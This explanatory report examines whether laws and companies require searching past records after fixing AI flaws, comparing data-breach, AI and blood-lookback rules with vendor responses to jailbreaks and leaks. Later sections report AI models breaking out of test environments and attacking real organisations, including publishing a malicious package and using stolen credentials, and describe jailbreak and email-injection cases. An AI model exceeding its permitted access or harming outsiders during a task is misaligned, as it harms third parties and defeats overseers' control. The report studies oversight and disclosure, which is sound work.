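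At each clinic, the remaining 30 days of logs show that the assistant sent 12 conversations to the wrong accounts, but not whether anyone opened them. Once the provider tells the Dublin clinic this, the clinic is aware of a breach and has 72 hours to notify its regulator, because it could hardly claim that exposing conversations about people's health is unlikely to put them at risk. It has to tell the 12 patients only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, which is a matter of judgement when nobody knows whether the recipients read anything.

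The Ohio clinic has up to 60 days, but the law presumes a breach, so the clinic must write to all 12 patients unless it can show a low probability of compromise. Because the viewing records are missing, it has no evidence on one of the four factors, which makes it harder to avoid telling patients. The same gap gives the Dublin clinic some discretion about telling its patients.

The first ten days are harder to handle because their records were deleted. Twelve wrong deliveries in 30 days is 0.4 a day, so if the rate was steady, there were probably about four more in those ten days. The Dublin clinic can include these in its report to the regulator, because Article 33 accepts approximate numbers and later additions. The Ohio clinic has to notify each patient whose information it reasonably believes the bug exposed. It can't identify the four from an estimate, so it must either write to everyone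 who used the assistant in that period or leave some victims uninformed.

Suppose instead that the 30 days of surviving logs show no wrong deliveries. The Dublin clinic has no reasonable certainty that a breach occurred, and the presumption does not apply to the Ohio clinic. Both clinics can lawfully say nothing, even though neither can check a quarter of the exposure window.

The difference matters if a patient brings in a printout in September of someone else's conversation from those ten days. The Dublin clinic becomes aware of the breach when it sees the printout, so its 72 hours start then, though its regulator may still ask whether it acted properly on the first alert in March. In Ohio, the regulator can ask when reasonable diligence would have uncovered the same disclosure. If the provider had a backup that nobody checked, and searching it would have revealed the disclosure by 6 March,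 the Ohio clinic's 60-day deadline passed on 5 May, four months before it saw the printout.

### Products with known attackers

The EU also regulates product flaws, whether or not they expose personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act covers *products with digital elements*, broadly software and connected devices supplied on the EU market. Its Article 14 reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products sold before then.

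The duties begin when a manufacturer becomes aware of an *actively exploited vulnerability* in its product. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A good-faith demonstration by a researcher does not start the reporting deadline. As with CISA's catalogue, someone has to find evidence of exploitation first, and Article 14 does not require the manufacturer to search for it.

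The final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so an interim mitigation is enough to start this period. The report must describe the vulnerability, its severity and its impact, but it must include information about the attacker only if available. A manufacturer that has not searched its records may still meet the deadline, though it will have less to report.

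This law covers only some hosted AI services. It applies to processing on remote servers if the product needs that processing for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the software that does it or is responsible for that software. An assistant built into office software on a laptop probably meets this test even though the model runs in a data centre. A chatbot that people use only through a website probably falls outside the law, though other EU cybersecurity rules may apply. Jailbreaks are doubtful cases even in a covered product, because the user is abusing a service he has permission to use and may not have broken into anyone's system.

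### AI laws start from harm

Laws written specifically for AI do little to fill this gap, because most of their reporting duties begin only once the company knows about serious harm.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Does a jailbreak alone count? | Does it require a search of past use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Relevant information about a serious incident; report without undue delay | No | Not expressly, though providers must keep track of serious incidents |
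| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of a serious incident; usually up to 15 days | No | Only an investigation of the reported incident |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious incident; 2 to 15 days | No | Not expressly; signatories look for incidents in outside sources |
| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident; 15 days | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Finding out that a critical safety incident has occurred; 72 hours | Generally no | No |

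Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as some that select job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Both use the same definition of a serious incident, which is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A successful jailbreak can cause such an incident but is not one in itself.

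Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report an incident once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The deadline is 15 days, shortened to ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but by then it already knows of a harmful event. Article 72 comes closer to requiring a search of past interactions, because it requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. However, it does not specify any review after a new flaw is found.

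These rules apply to few systems so far. The EU postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 in the AI part of its simplification package, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 55. Its reporting deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. To find incidents, signatories agree to check sources such as police reports, the news, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for users and business customers to report problems. These methods can find cases where the harm is already visible. They are unlikely to reveal that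 someone has obtained dangerous instructions but not yet used them, because such a case might appear only in the provider's own records.

Once a serious incident is known, the Code also requires the signatory to analyse its root cause, including the inputs involved and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. That could lead to a search for the same jailbreak in other conversations. The search would come after the harm, whereas a look-back review after a partial fix might prevent some of it.

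California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of *frontier models*, which the law defines as models trained with a very large amount of computation. A critical safety incident under the law can be an injury or death that results from tampering with a model, theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or loss of control over it. It can also be harm from a *catastrophic risk*, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The only other kind of incident is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

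Tricking a model into giving forbidden instructions does not fit any of these categories unless grave harm follows. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act has no clause like the reasonable-diligence clause in US health law. It does require the state to offer a channel for the public to report incidents, so the state does not depend entirely on what developers choose to look for.

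New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering a serious jailbreak. Its definition of a safety incident included a critical failure of technical controls, if the failure provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 72-hour reporting period could also begin when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's, so a jailbreak without serious consequences is now unlikely to qualify.

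If the company in the running example had partly fixed a jailbreak that gave people help with weapons, it would therefore have nothing to report under most of these laws. Some of the 200 million conversations might contain the kind of help that worried legislators, but the company could wait for the police or a newspaper to find out.

### When it pays not to look

When a reporting deadline starts only once a company discovers abuse, searching for past abuse can be expensive for the company. The search may reveal something it has to report, which may lead to fines and claims for damages. If the company does not look, it avoids these costs unless someone else uncovers the abuse.

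This incentive can be strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that someone abused a flaw. A search would cost €200,000 and would certainly find any abuse. Notifying people and settling their claims would cost €5 million. If there was abuse, there is a 20% chance that it will become public without a search. The expected cost is €200,000 + 10% × €5 million = €700,000 with a search and 10% × 20% × €5 million = €100,000 without one. A company that considered only these costs would not search.

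A diligence rule adds a penalty for a company that should have looked and did not, but the company pays it only if the abuse comes to light. With these numbers, the penalty would have to exceed €30 million for searching to be cheaper. If the chance of outside exposure were 80%, a penalty of €3.75 million would be enough. Diligence rules therefore work better when victims, researchers or employees can also discover what happened, and they work poorly when only the provider has records.

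A presumption of breach gives the company a reason to search even if no outsider ever finds out. If it had to treat the flaw as a breach until it could show otherwise, doing nothing would cost it €5 million, so it would spend €200,000 on a search that would probably clear it. It would also have a reason to keep good logs, since these would be its evidence. US health law does not go this far, because its presumption begins with an actual disclosure. But if the presumption began with the flaw itself, and the chance of abuse were 10%, nine in ten companies that did not search would be warning people about something that never happened. Such a presumption would also be hard to apply to jailbreaks, where the company often has no identifiable victims to notify.

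Companies also have non-legal reasons to review past interactions, such as protecting their customers and stopping an attacker who is still active. Still, two incidents in 2026 suggest that outside events can prompt a review. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, compared Anthropic's review of its cyber evaluations with OpenAI's handling of the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases, the company whose models caused the incident held the main evidence but reviewed it only after an unrelated event. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's disclosure, and at least some of the affected organisations learned what had happened months after the earliest activity. The comparison shows that relevant records can go unread for months when nothing obliges anyone to open them. It does not show that either company was avoiding bad news, and Anthropic notified the organisations within days of starting its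 review.

The firm suggests that organisations check whether their contracts require AI providers to notify them of incidents that begin in the provider's systems and reach their own. Such a clause covers only incidents the provider already knows about, unless the contract also requires the provider to search for others after a specified event.

### A complete look-back rule for blood

US blood centres work under a rule that does name such an event. A donor who tests positive today may have been infectious when giving blood months ago, and other people may already have received that blood. Turning the donor away, like a partial fix, does nothing for them. The regulations, in the eCFR, therefore require what they call a "lookback". Section 610.46 covers HIV and section 610.47 covers hepatitis C, with almost identical steps:

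1. **Trigger:** a donor's screening test is reactive, which means that it indicates infection, or the blood centre receives other reliable information that the donor is infected.
2. **Search:** within three calendar days, the centre must review its records to identify the donor's earlier donations.
3. **Containment:** the centre must quarantine any of this blood that is still in date and intended for patients, and notify the *consignees*, such as hospitals, that received some of it so that they do the same.
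4. **Test results:** the centre must test the new donation further and send consignees the result within 45 calendar days of the reactive test.
5. **Notice to recipients:** if the further test is positive, the consignee must make reasonable attempts within 12 weeks of receiving the result to tell patients who received the earlier blood, or their doctors, that they need testing and counselling.

A sign that past donations might have been dangerous is enough to require a search, even if nobody has shown that a patient became ill. The blood centre cannot decide whether the search is worthwhile. If no further test is available, the reactive screening result is enough to require notice to recipients.

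The rule also sets a definite search period, which normally begins 12 months before the donor's most recent negative screening tests. Suppose a donor tests negative on 1 February 2026 and reactive on 1 June. The centre must search back to 1 February 2025, because a recently infected person can still test negative. If the June test detects the virus itself but no antibodies yet, the infection is probably recent, and the search goes back only 12 months from the June test.

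The period can still lie far in the past. If the donor last gave blood in 2018 and returns in 2026, the centre needs records from 2017 and 2018. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the current rules in 2007, it also extended the record retention period to ten years. A duty to search records would be of little use if a company could delete them before the duty was triggered.

The rule exempts pooled blood components from its quarantine steps if they will go only into products whose manufacturing process has a proven way of removing viruses. It requires patients to be notified only after further testing, where such testing is available, so a false alarm about a donor need not frighten everyone who received the blood.

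An AI company could set its search period the same way, starting from the last test that showed the safeguard to be effective and adding a margin in case that test missed the flaw. Finding the affected cases would be harder. A blood centre knows which donations came from the donor and where it sent them, so it need only check a few records. The company in the running example knows only that any of 200 million conversations might be affected, and it has to find the abuse before it knows whom to warn.

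## What did companies say about past abuse when they fixed jailbreaks and leaks?

The law seldom requires a provider to search for past abuse of a flaw, so companies mostly decide what to say about it. OpenAI, after a ChatGPT bug in March 2023, was the only company in the seven cases compared here to describe a search of its logs and estimate how many customers the flaw might have affected. Microsoft twice reassured its customers without describing a search. The vendors said little or nothing about who might already have used the jailbreaks.

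| Case | How long the flaw was open | Repair | What the company said about earlier use | Evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak, 2023 | At least nine hours | Service taken offline, then a patch the same week | The bug may have exposed payment data of 1.2% of active Plus subscribers | A log search and a full account of the cause |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | At least five months | First attempt in April, full fix by June | Nobody exploited it | None in its statements |
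| Two jailbreaks across eight services, 2025 | Start unknown | Some vendors changed their services | Nothing | None |
| Copilot and confidential emails, 2026 | At least four weeks | Fix began on 3 February and took weeks to reach everyone | Nobody saw anything they had no right to see | An explanation of whose emails Copilot used |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | About three days | Suspension on 12 June, new filter by 30 June | No jailbreak reported to it had led to harm | Tests of what other models could do |
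| LiteLLM, 2026 | Still open after the first patch | A patch that researchers bypassed | No statement reported | None; outsiders recorded attacks |
| ChatGPT shared links, 2026 | At least eight days | Full fix on 26 October | No statement reported | None |

These cases are not a representative sample. Each became public because a researcher published it, customers complained or a government stepped in. A company that quietly searched its records after a private report would not appear in the table. Outsiders also cannot check the companies' statements against the logs. The comparison can show what companies have been willing to say and what OpenAI was able to establish within a week, but not how often providers search their records or find abuse.

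### A leak that OpenAI could measure

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and explained the cause later that week. ChatGPT's servers fetched cached account data through a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data was in the format the server expected, and ChatGPT showed it to the wrong person.

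OpenAI restored ChatGPT in stages. Its status page, *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), shows that users could chat again while their conversation history was still unavailable. Whether or not OpenAI intended it, this temporarily prevented further leaks of conversation titles, because ChatGPT had no titles to display.

Users had noticed only the exposed chat titles. "Upon deeper investigation", OpenAI found that the same bug might also have exposed payment data of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March. The data included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of a credit card. If OpenAI had stopped investigating once it had fixed the bug, it might have told its customers about the titles and never learned about the payment data.

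The 1.2% are subscribers whose data the bug may have made visible, a larger group than those whose data somebody saw. A stranger could see the data only by opening a confirmation email sent to the wrong address or by visiting the subscription page during those nine hours. OpenAI therefore believed that the number of people whose data had reached someone else was "extremely low", but it gave no figure. It also left out the total number of active subscribers, so readers cannot convert the percentage into a number of people.

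The nine-hour window began when OpenAI made a server change that caused many more cancelled requests. The faulty code was already there, so data could have been exposed earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that misdirected emails and wrong payment pages might have occurred before 20 March, but said it had not confirmed any instances. It did not say how far back it had looked. It later improved its logging to detect when such errors were happening, which suggests that the older logs were less suited to finding them.

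OpenAI's account is still the fullest of the seven. The company ran a program over its logs to check that messages were available only to the right user, combined several sources of data to identify the affected subscribers, and notified them. The type of bug made this review easier, because when software delivers data to the wrong account, a program can compare the owner with the recipient and flag any mismatch without understanding the text. A jailbreak leaves no such mismatch, because the user who asked for the answer is also the one who received it.

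### Two reassurances about Copilot

EchoLeak, the flaw that let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private files, would have been harder to trace because Copilot was reading its user's mail and files as it normally did. A Microsoft spokesperson nevertheless told Goldman that Aim's report had allowed the company to address the flaw "before our customers were impacted". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks. Windows Central reported that Microsoft also said bad actors had not accessed sensitive user data.

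Gruss, whose firm found the flaw, was more cautious. He told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted customers, and that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk until recently. Microsoft's claim was stronger because it was about what had happened, not just what people knew. The company may have had good grounds for it, since it holds the logs. But in these statements Microsoft did not say which records it searched, how far back it went, or how it would have recognised an attack. Customers could not tell whether it had reviewed past activity or had simply received no complaints.

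On 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public, CISA entered "none" in the exploitation field of the flaw's public record, which GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces. The entry matches Microsoft's account, but it probably reflects what Microsoft and others had reported, since CISA does not run Copilot and presumably could not read its logs.

In the same record, CISA marked the attack as automatable and its technical impact as total. CISA's June 2026 triage rule covers only flaws with known exploitation, so it would not have required anyone to look for earlier attacks, even if it had existed by then and had applied to Microsoft's servers.

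The second Copilot case, in early 2026, involved no attacker. An organisation can label an email confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing it. Copilot Chat processed emails in the Drafts and Sent Items folders despite such policies. In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue", according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

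Microsoft found the cause and began to deploy a fix within three hours of first logging the problem, according to alerts that The Stack saw. On 19 February, more than two weeks after the rollout began, some customers still did not have the fix. Microsoft expected to finish by its next update on 24 February.

It is also unclear when the bug first appeared. Microsoft dated it to 21 January. Office365ITPros says customers first reported the bug that day, but The Stack could not establish whether the date marked the first reports or an update that broke the policy. If the bug was as old as the policy, a search starting on 21 January would start too late.

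Microsoft told The Stack that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The company reasoned that Copilot had drawn only on emails that the user had written. This argument is based on how the system works, so Microsoft could make it without searching the records. If it is correct, it applies to every email in the exposure window, including any from before 21 January.

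However, the argument covers only whether the wrong person saw an email. Organisations use these policies to keep sensitive material away from the assistant altogether. Microsoft did not say in its statement how many protected emails Copilot had processed. It also did not answer The Stack's questions about whether Copilot had sent any data out of an organisation or past its internal boundaries. On 18 February Microsoft said it was contacting "a subset" of affected users, so it could presumably identify at least some of them.

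Customers had little chance of finding out what Copilot had done before the fix. Tony Redmond of Office365ITPros learned from a reader's comment that the bug had affected his own organisation. He tested Copilot after the fix had arrived, and it correctly declined to reveal the contents of a confidential email. This confirmed that the policy now worked, but he still couldn't tell what Copilot had done in January. He called on Microsoft to publish a post-incident report explaining what had happened.

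### What vendors said about jailbreaks

In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), a note on two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on several companies' services. It lists eight services that the first jailbreak affected, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The second affected all eight except Meta's. The centre rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get help with weapons, phishing emails or malware.

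CERT/CC notified five of the vendors on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, which gave them between 17 and 50 days to respond before it published its note on 25 April. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but the note reproduces only DeepSeek's statement. CERT/CC recorded receiving no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. The note has no entry for Microsoft, although it lists Copilot as an affected service.

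DeepSeek did not mention past use. It called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. This classification may help explain why companies generally said nothing about past use. A company that regards jailbreaks as routine has little reason to search old conversations when a new one is reported.

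The other vendors may have searched without telling CERT/CC. They had an unusually good opportunity to do so, because each could have looked for the same phrases in its stored prompts, and a vendor that found a new variation could have warned the rest. Such a search would mainly have caught people who copied the wording, because both methods let users make up their own scenarios or questions, and a careful abuser could also have changed the rest of the prompt.

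Anthropic said more about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Because of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic considered the flaw in its safeguards too minor to justify a suspension.

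The exposure window was short. Willison (2026), who was using a script to call the model repeatedly, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, about three days after launch.

On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received no disclosure of a concerning jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". This covers only what people had chosen to report, and somebody who had used the jailbreak to prepare an attack would have had no reason to tell Anthropic.

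Anthropic relied mainly on a different argument, about how much the jailbreak had helped anyone. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration of an attack. If the jailbreak offered only what people could get elsewhere, its earlier users gained little from it, which is a good reason to give a search for past abuse lower priority. But the tests covered only the examples in Amazon's report. Another user might have had better results with the same technique on different software, and only the stored conversations could show whether anyone did.

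Anthropic probably still had all the conversations from the three-day window when it announced its new filter on 30 June. It had required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could "research and mitigate jailbreaks". If it kept each conversation for 30 days, those from launch day would have lasted until 9 July. Neither of its two posts mentions searching them. It may have done so without announcing it, since *Redeploying Fable 5* lists "retroactively analyzing patterns of misuse" among Anthropic's defences. Anthropic did publish the results of its review of cyber evaluations, but that covered its own test runs.

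Anthropic says the new filter blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The block rate therefore matters less than Anthropic's other claim, that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The Decoder pointed out that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

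### What outsiders can find

In 2026 the security firm TrendAI bypassed the patch for a flaw it had reported in LiteLLM, a program that businesses use to connect their systems to various AI models. The bypass took less than a second. LiteLLM's version history showed that its developers had used AI to write the patch. According to Elektroniktidningen's *AI:s säkerhetspatch knäcktes på en sekund*, TrendAI attributes such failures to the tendency of language models to copy common repairs, which may stop one attack but leave the underlying flaw in place.

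TrendAI also looked at 4,459 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet. About 2,900 (65%) ran a version older than the patch, and the patch did not fully protect the others. By then, TrendAI's decoy systems, known as *honeypots*, had already recorded attempts to use the flaw to steal logins for cloud services. CISA also listed the flaw in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

A decoy can show that attackers are trying a method, but not whether they succeeded against anyone else. Those attempts are still a reason for a business that runs LiteLLM to search its own logs. If it searched them when it installed the first patch, it has to search the logs from the period since then.

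Outsiders could gather this evidence because LiteLLM runs on its users' own machines, so a researcher can set up a copy and watch who attacks it. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with ChatGPT. Outside researchers can test whether a fix works, but they can't see what happened before it.

Check Point demonstrated that a malicious custom version of ChatGPT could exploit a gap in Lockdown Mode to silently send a user's messages to an attacker. On 18 September 2026, OpenAI told Check Point that it had closed the gap. Check Point repeated its test and confirmed that the method no longer worked. InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026) notes that the research demonstrates possible attacks and does not document any mass theft of real conversations.

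The other flaw could expose all of a user's private chats if the user opened a shared ChatGPT link prepared by an attacker. The firm Parameter Labs reported it on 18 October. OpenAI confirmed the threat three days later, raised the flaw's rating to critical, and finished the repair on 26 October. According to РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання*, Parameter stressed that it had used only its own test accounts and that its tests had harmed no ordinary users. That statement covers only Parameter's tests, not whether somebody else had found the flaw before 18 October. Neither InfoCom nor РБК-Україна reports any statement from OpenAI about whether anyone had exploited the flaw earlier.

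### What Anthropic has promised in writing

When it brought Fable 5 back, Anthropic also made commitments about future jailbreaks. For the most severe ones, it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". It is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will "quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts" and share its new safeguards so the government can test them.

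These promises cover how quickly Anthropic responds and whom it tells. An investigation might well include a search of past conversations, but Anthropic does not commit to searching them. It also does not promise to publish what an investigation finds about earlier use.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. In an early draft, Anthropic proposes five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak receives points on four criteria:

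- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks the same technique helps with
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The total sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise it, for example if no repair is possible in the near term, but may not lower it. The draft has no step for finding out whether anyone has already used the jailbreak.

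Evidence of past use would still affect how a jailbreak is classified. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. But as with CISA's catalogue, nobody is assigned to look for such abuse.

The gap is clearest in the discoverability score. In the draft, Anthropic gives a jailbreak no points for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. But someone else may have found the same method independently and told no one. Before assuming the method is secret, reviewers could search recent conversations for it.

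The draft's measure of capability gain could also mislead a review of past interactions. Anthropic compares what a jailbreak enables with what other tools can do on the day of the assessment, and illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, and the assessment would end there with the lowest level.

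This makes sense for deciding what to block now. But if the exposure window is long, somebody may have used the jailbreak while it still gave them an advantage, and later, better scanners don't reduce the damage. A reviewer of old conversations would have to score each one against the tools available at the time.

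## What did the large transcript reviews of 2026 find?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each searched a large body of records from test and training runs, in which a model works on an exercise set by the company. Neither review covered customers' conversations. Anthropic started its review because of another company's disclosure, not because it had partly fixed a flaw. The results are therefore poor evidence of how often customers abuse a flaw, or of how well a search would find a user who was trying to hide. They are useful because they document what happens when a company searches its records on this scale, including what the first attempt missed.

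### Anthropic's first search

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face after breaking out of an isolated test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review on Thursday 23 July to find out whether Claude had done anything similar. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day because it had found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the partner firm whose test environment it had used, and it published its findings on 30 July.

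A *transcript* is the record of a run, including the prompt, the model's written reasoning, the commands it gave and the results. Anthropic searched 141,006 transcripts from runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

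In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model then used against a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

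By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, which is the best argument in this episode for reviewing past interactions.

The evidence had been in Anthropic's records since April, when the earliest of the three incidents took place. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a sensible way to find common problems, but it can easily miss rare ones. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six affected runs.

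### The runs that the first search missed

The July search missed a fourth incident, from January. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across another set of runs that had had internet access. It scanned them and found the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, attributes the omission to the company's reliance on an "agentic search", which it used because of the volume of transcripts and its wish to disclose quickly. In such a search an AI agent typically chooses where to look, so it can miss a whole batch of records without anyone noticing.

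The starting list may also have been part of the problem. Anthropic had set out to search the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. But a mistaken belief about internet access had caused the incidents, so the company's understanding of its test environments was a weak guide to which ones needed checking.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried to abandon the task but couldn't because of a flaw in the test set-up. It then found the same route to the internet as a model in one of the July cases, gained administrator access to an outsider's system, and read personal information about one individual. Anthropic knew about that route in July and would have found this case too if it had checked every run for it.

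The discovery moved the earliest known incident from April back to January. The organisation affected had gone at least six months without a warning.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, logs of agents that had worked for other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

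| Search | Records | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet | Agentic search | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | A set of runs that the July search missed | A scan of that set | One more incident, in one run |
| Wider search, published in September | About 481 million transcripts | A first scan for signs of internet access, then a review by Claude of the 9.2 million it flagged | The same four incidents, and none of similar or worse severity |

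The last search covered more than twice as many records as the 200 million conversations in the running example. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August and published the result on 9 September, so the work took less than six weeks. The number of records is therefore not a good excuse for a large AI company to leave them unread. But as with OpenAI's log search in 2023, the task was easier than looking for jailbreaks, because the first stage could look for public IP addresses and web addresses. That stage left about 1.9% of the records to review.

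The scan found all four known cases again, including the one that the first search had missed. Four cases are too few to show that it rarely misses one, because a scan that caught only 70% of such cases would still find all four about one time in four. Anthropic also designed the scan after it knew what these cases looked like, which makes the result less reassuring.

The wording also does not rule out lesser problems. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had run automated monitors over recent internal evaluations. It found that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere, and it found no model that had broken out of its test environment to reach outside resources. The four incidents do not include every unauthorised action by Claude. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another on 4 August from its own testing of Mythos 5,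 and Anthropic left that case for a later assessment.

### Why three in 141,006 is not a failure rate

Three incidents in 141,006 tests don't give a reliable estimate of how often Claude attacks an outsider. Even the count is doubtful, since counting incidents gives a rate of one in 47,000 tests, while counting the six runs involved gives one in 23,500.

The larger problem is that the total includes every run in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, even if the connection was closed or Claude had no reason to use it. Three of the four incidents began when the model could not reach its intended target. A meaningful rate would count only runs with an open connection and an unreachable target, and there may have been very few of those.

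The wider search found seven affected runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, which is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of records, most of them from other kinds of work, not because Claude had become safer.

The rate can also be very high. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed test environment would produce, because the program running the exercise actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. The same model can therefore appear to misbehave almost never or most of the time, depending on which situations are counted.

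A provider that reviews customers' conversations could easily make the same mistake. If the company in the running example found 20 cases of abuse in its 200 million conversations, it could announce a rate of one in ten million. That sounds negligible, but each case might be a stolen password. A more useful report would give the number of victims, what each of them lost, and an estimate of how many cases the search missed.

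### Why Anthropic changed its account of the models

In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. The main evidence was that Claude regularly called the real internet a simulation in its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working out what to do next.

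By 31 August the company had added two faults in the models themselves to its explanation. The models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the September assessment, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator thezvi relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had also told Congress the incidents were a consequence of the misconfiguration, in a letter it later walked back.

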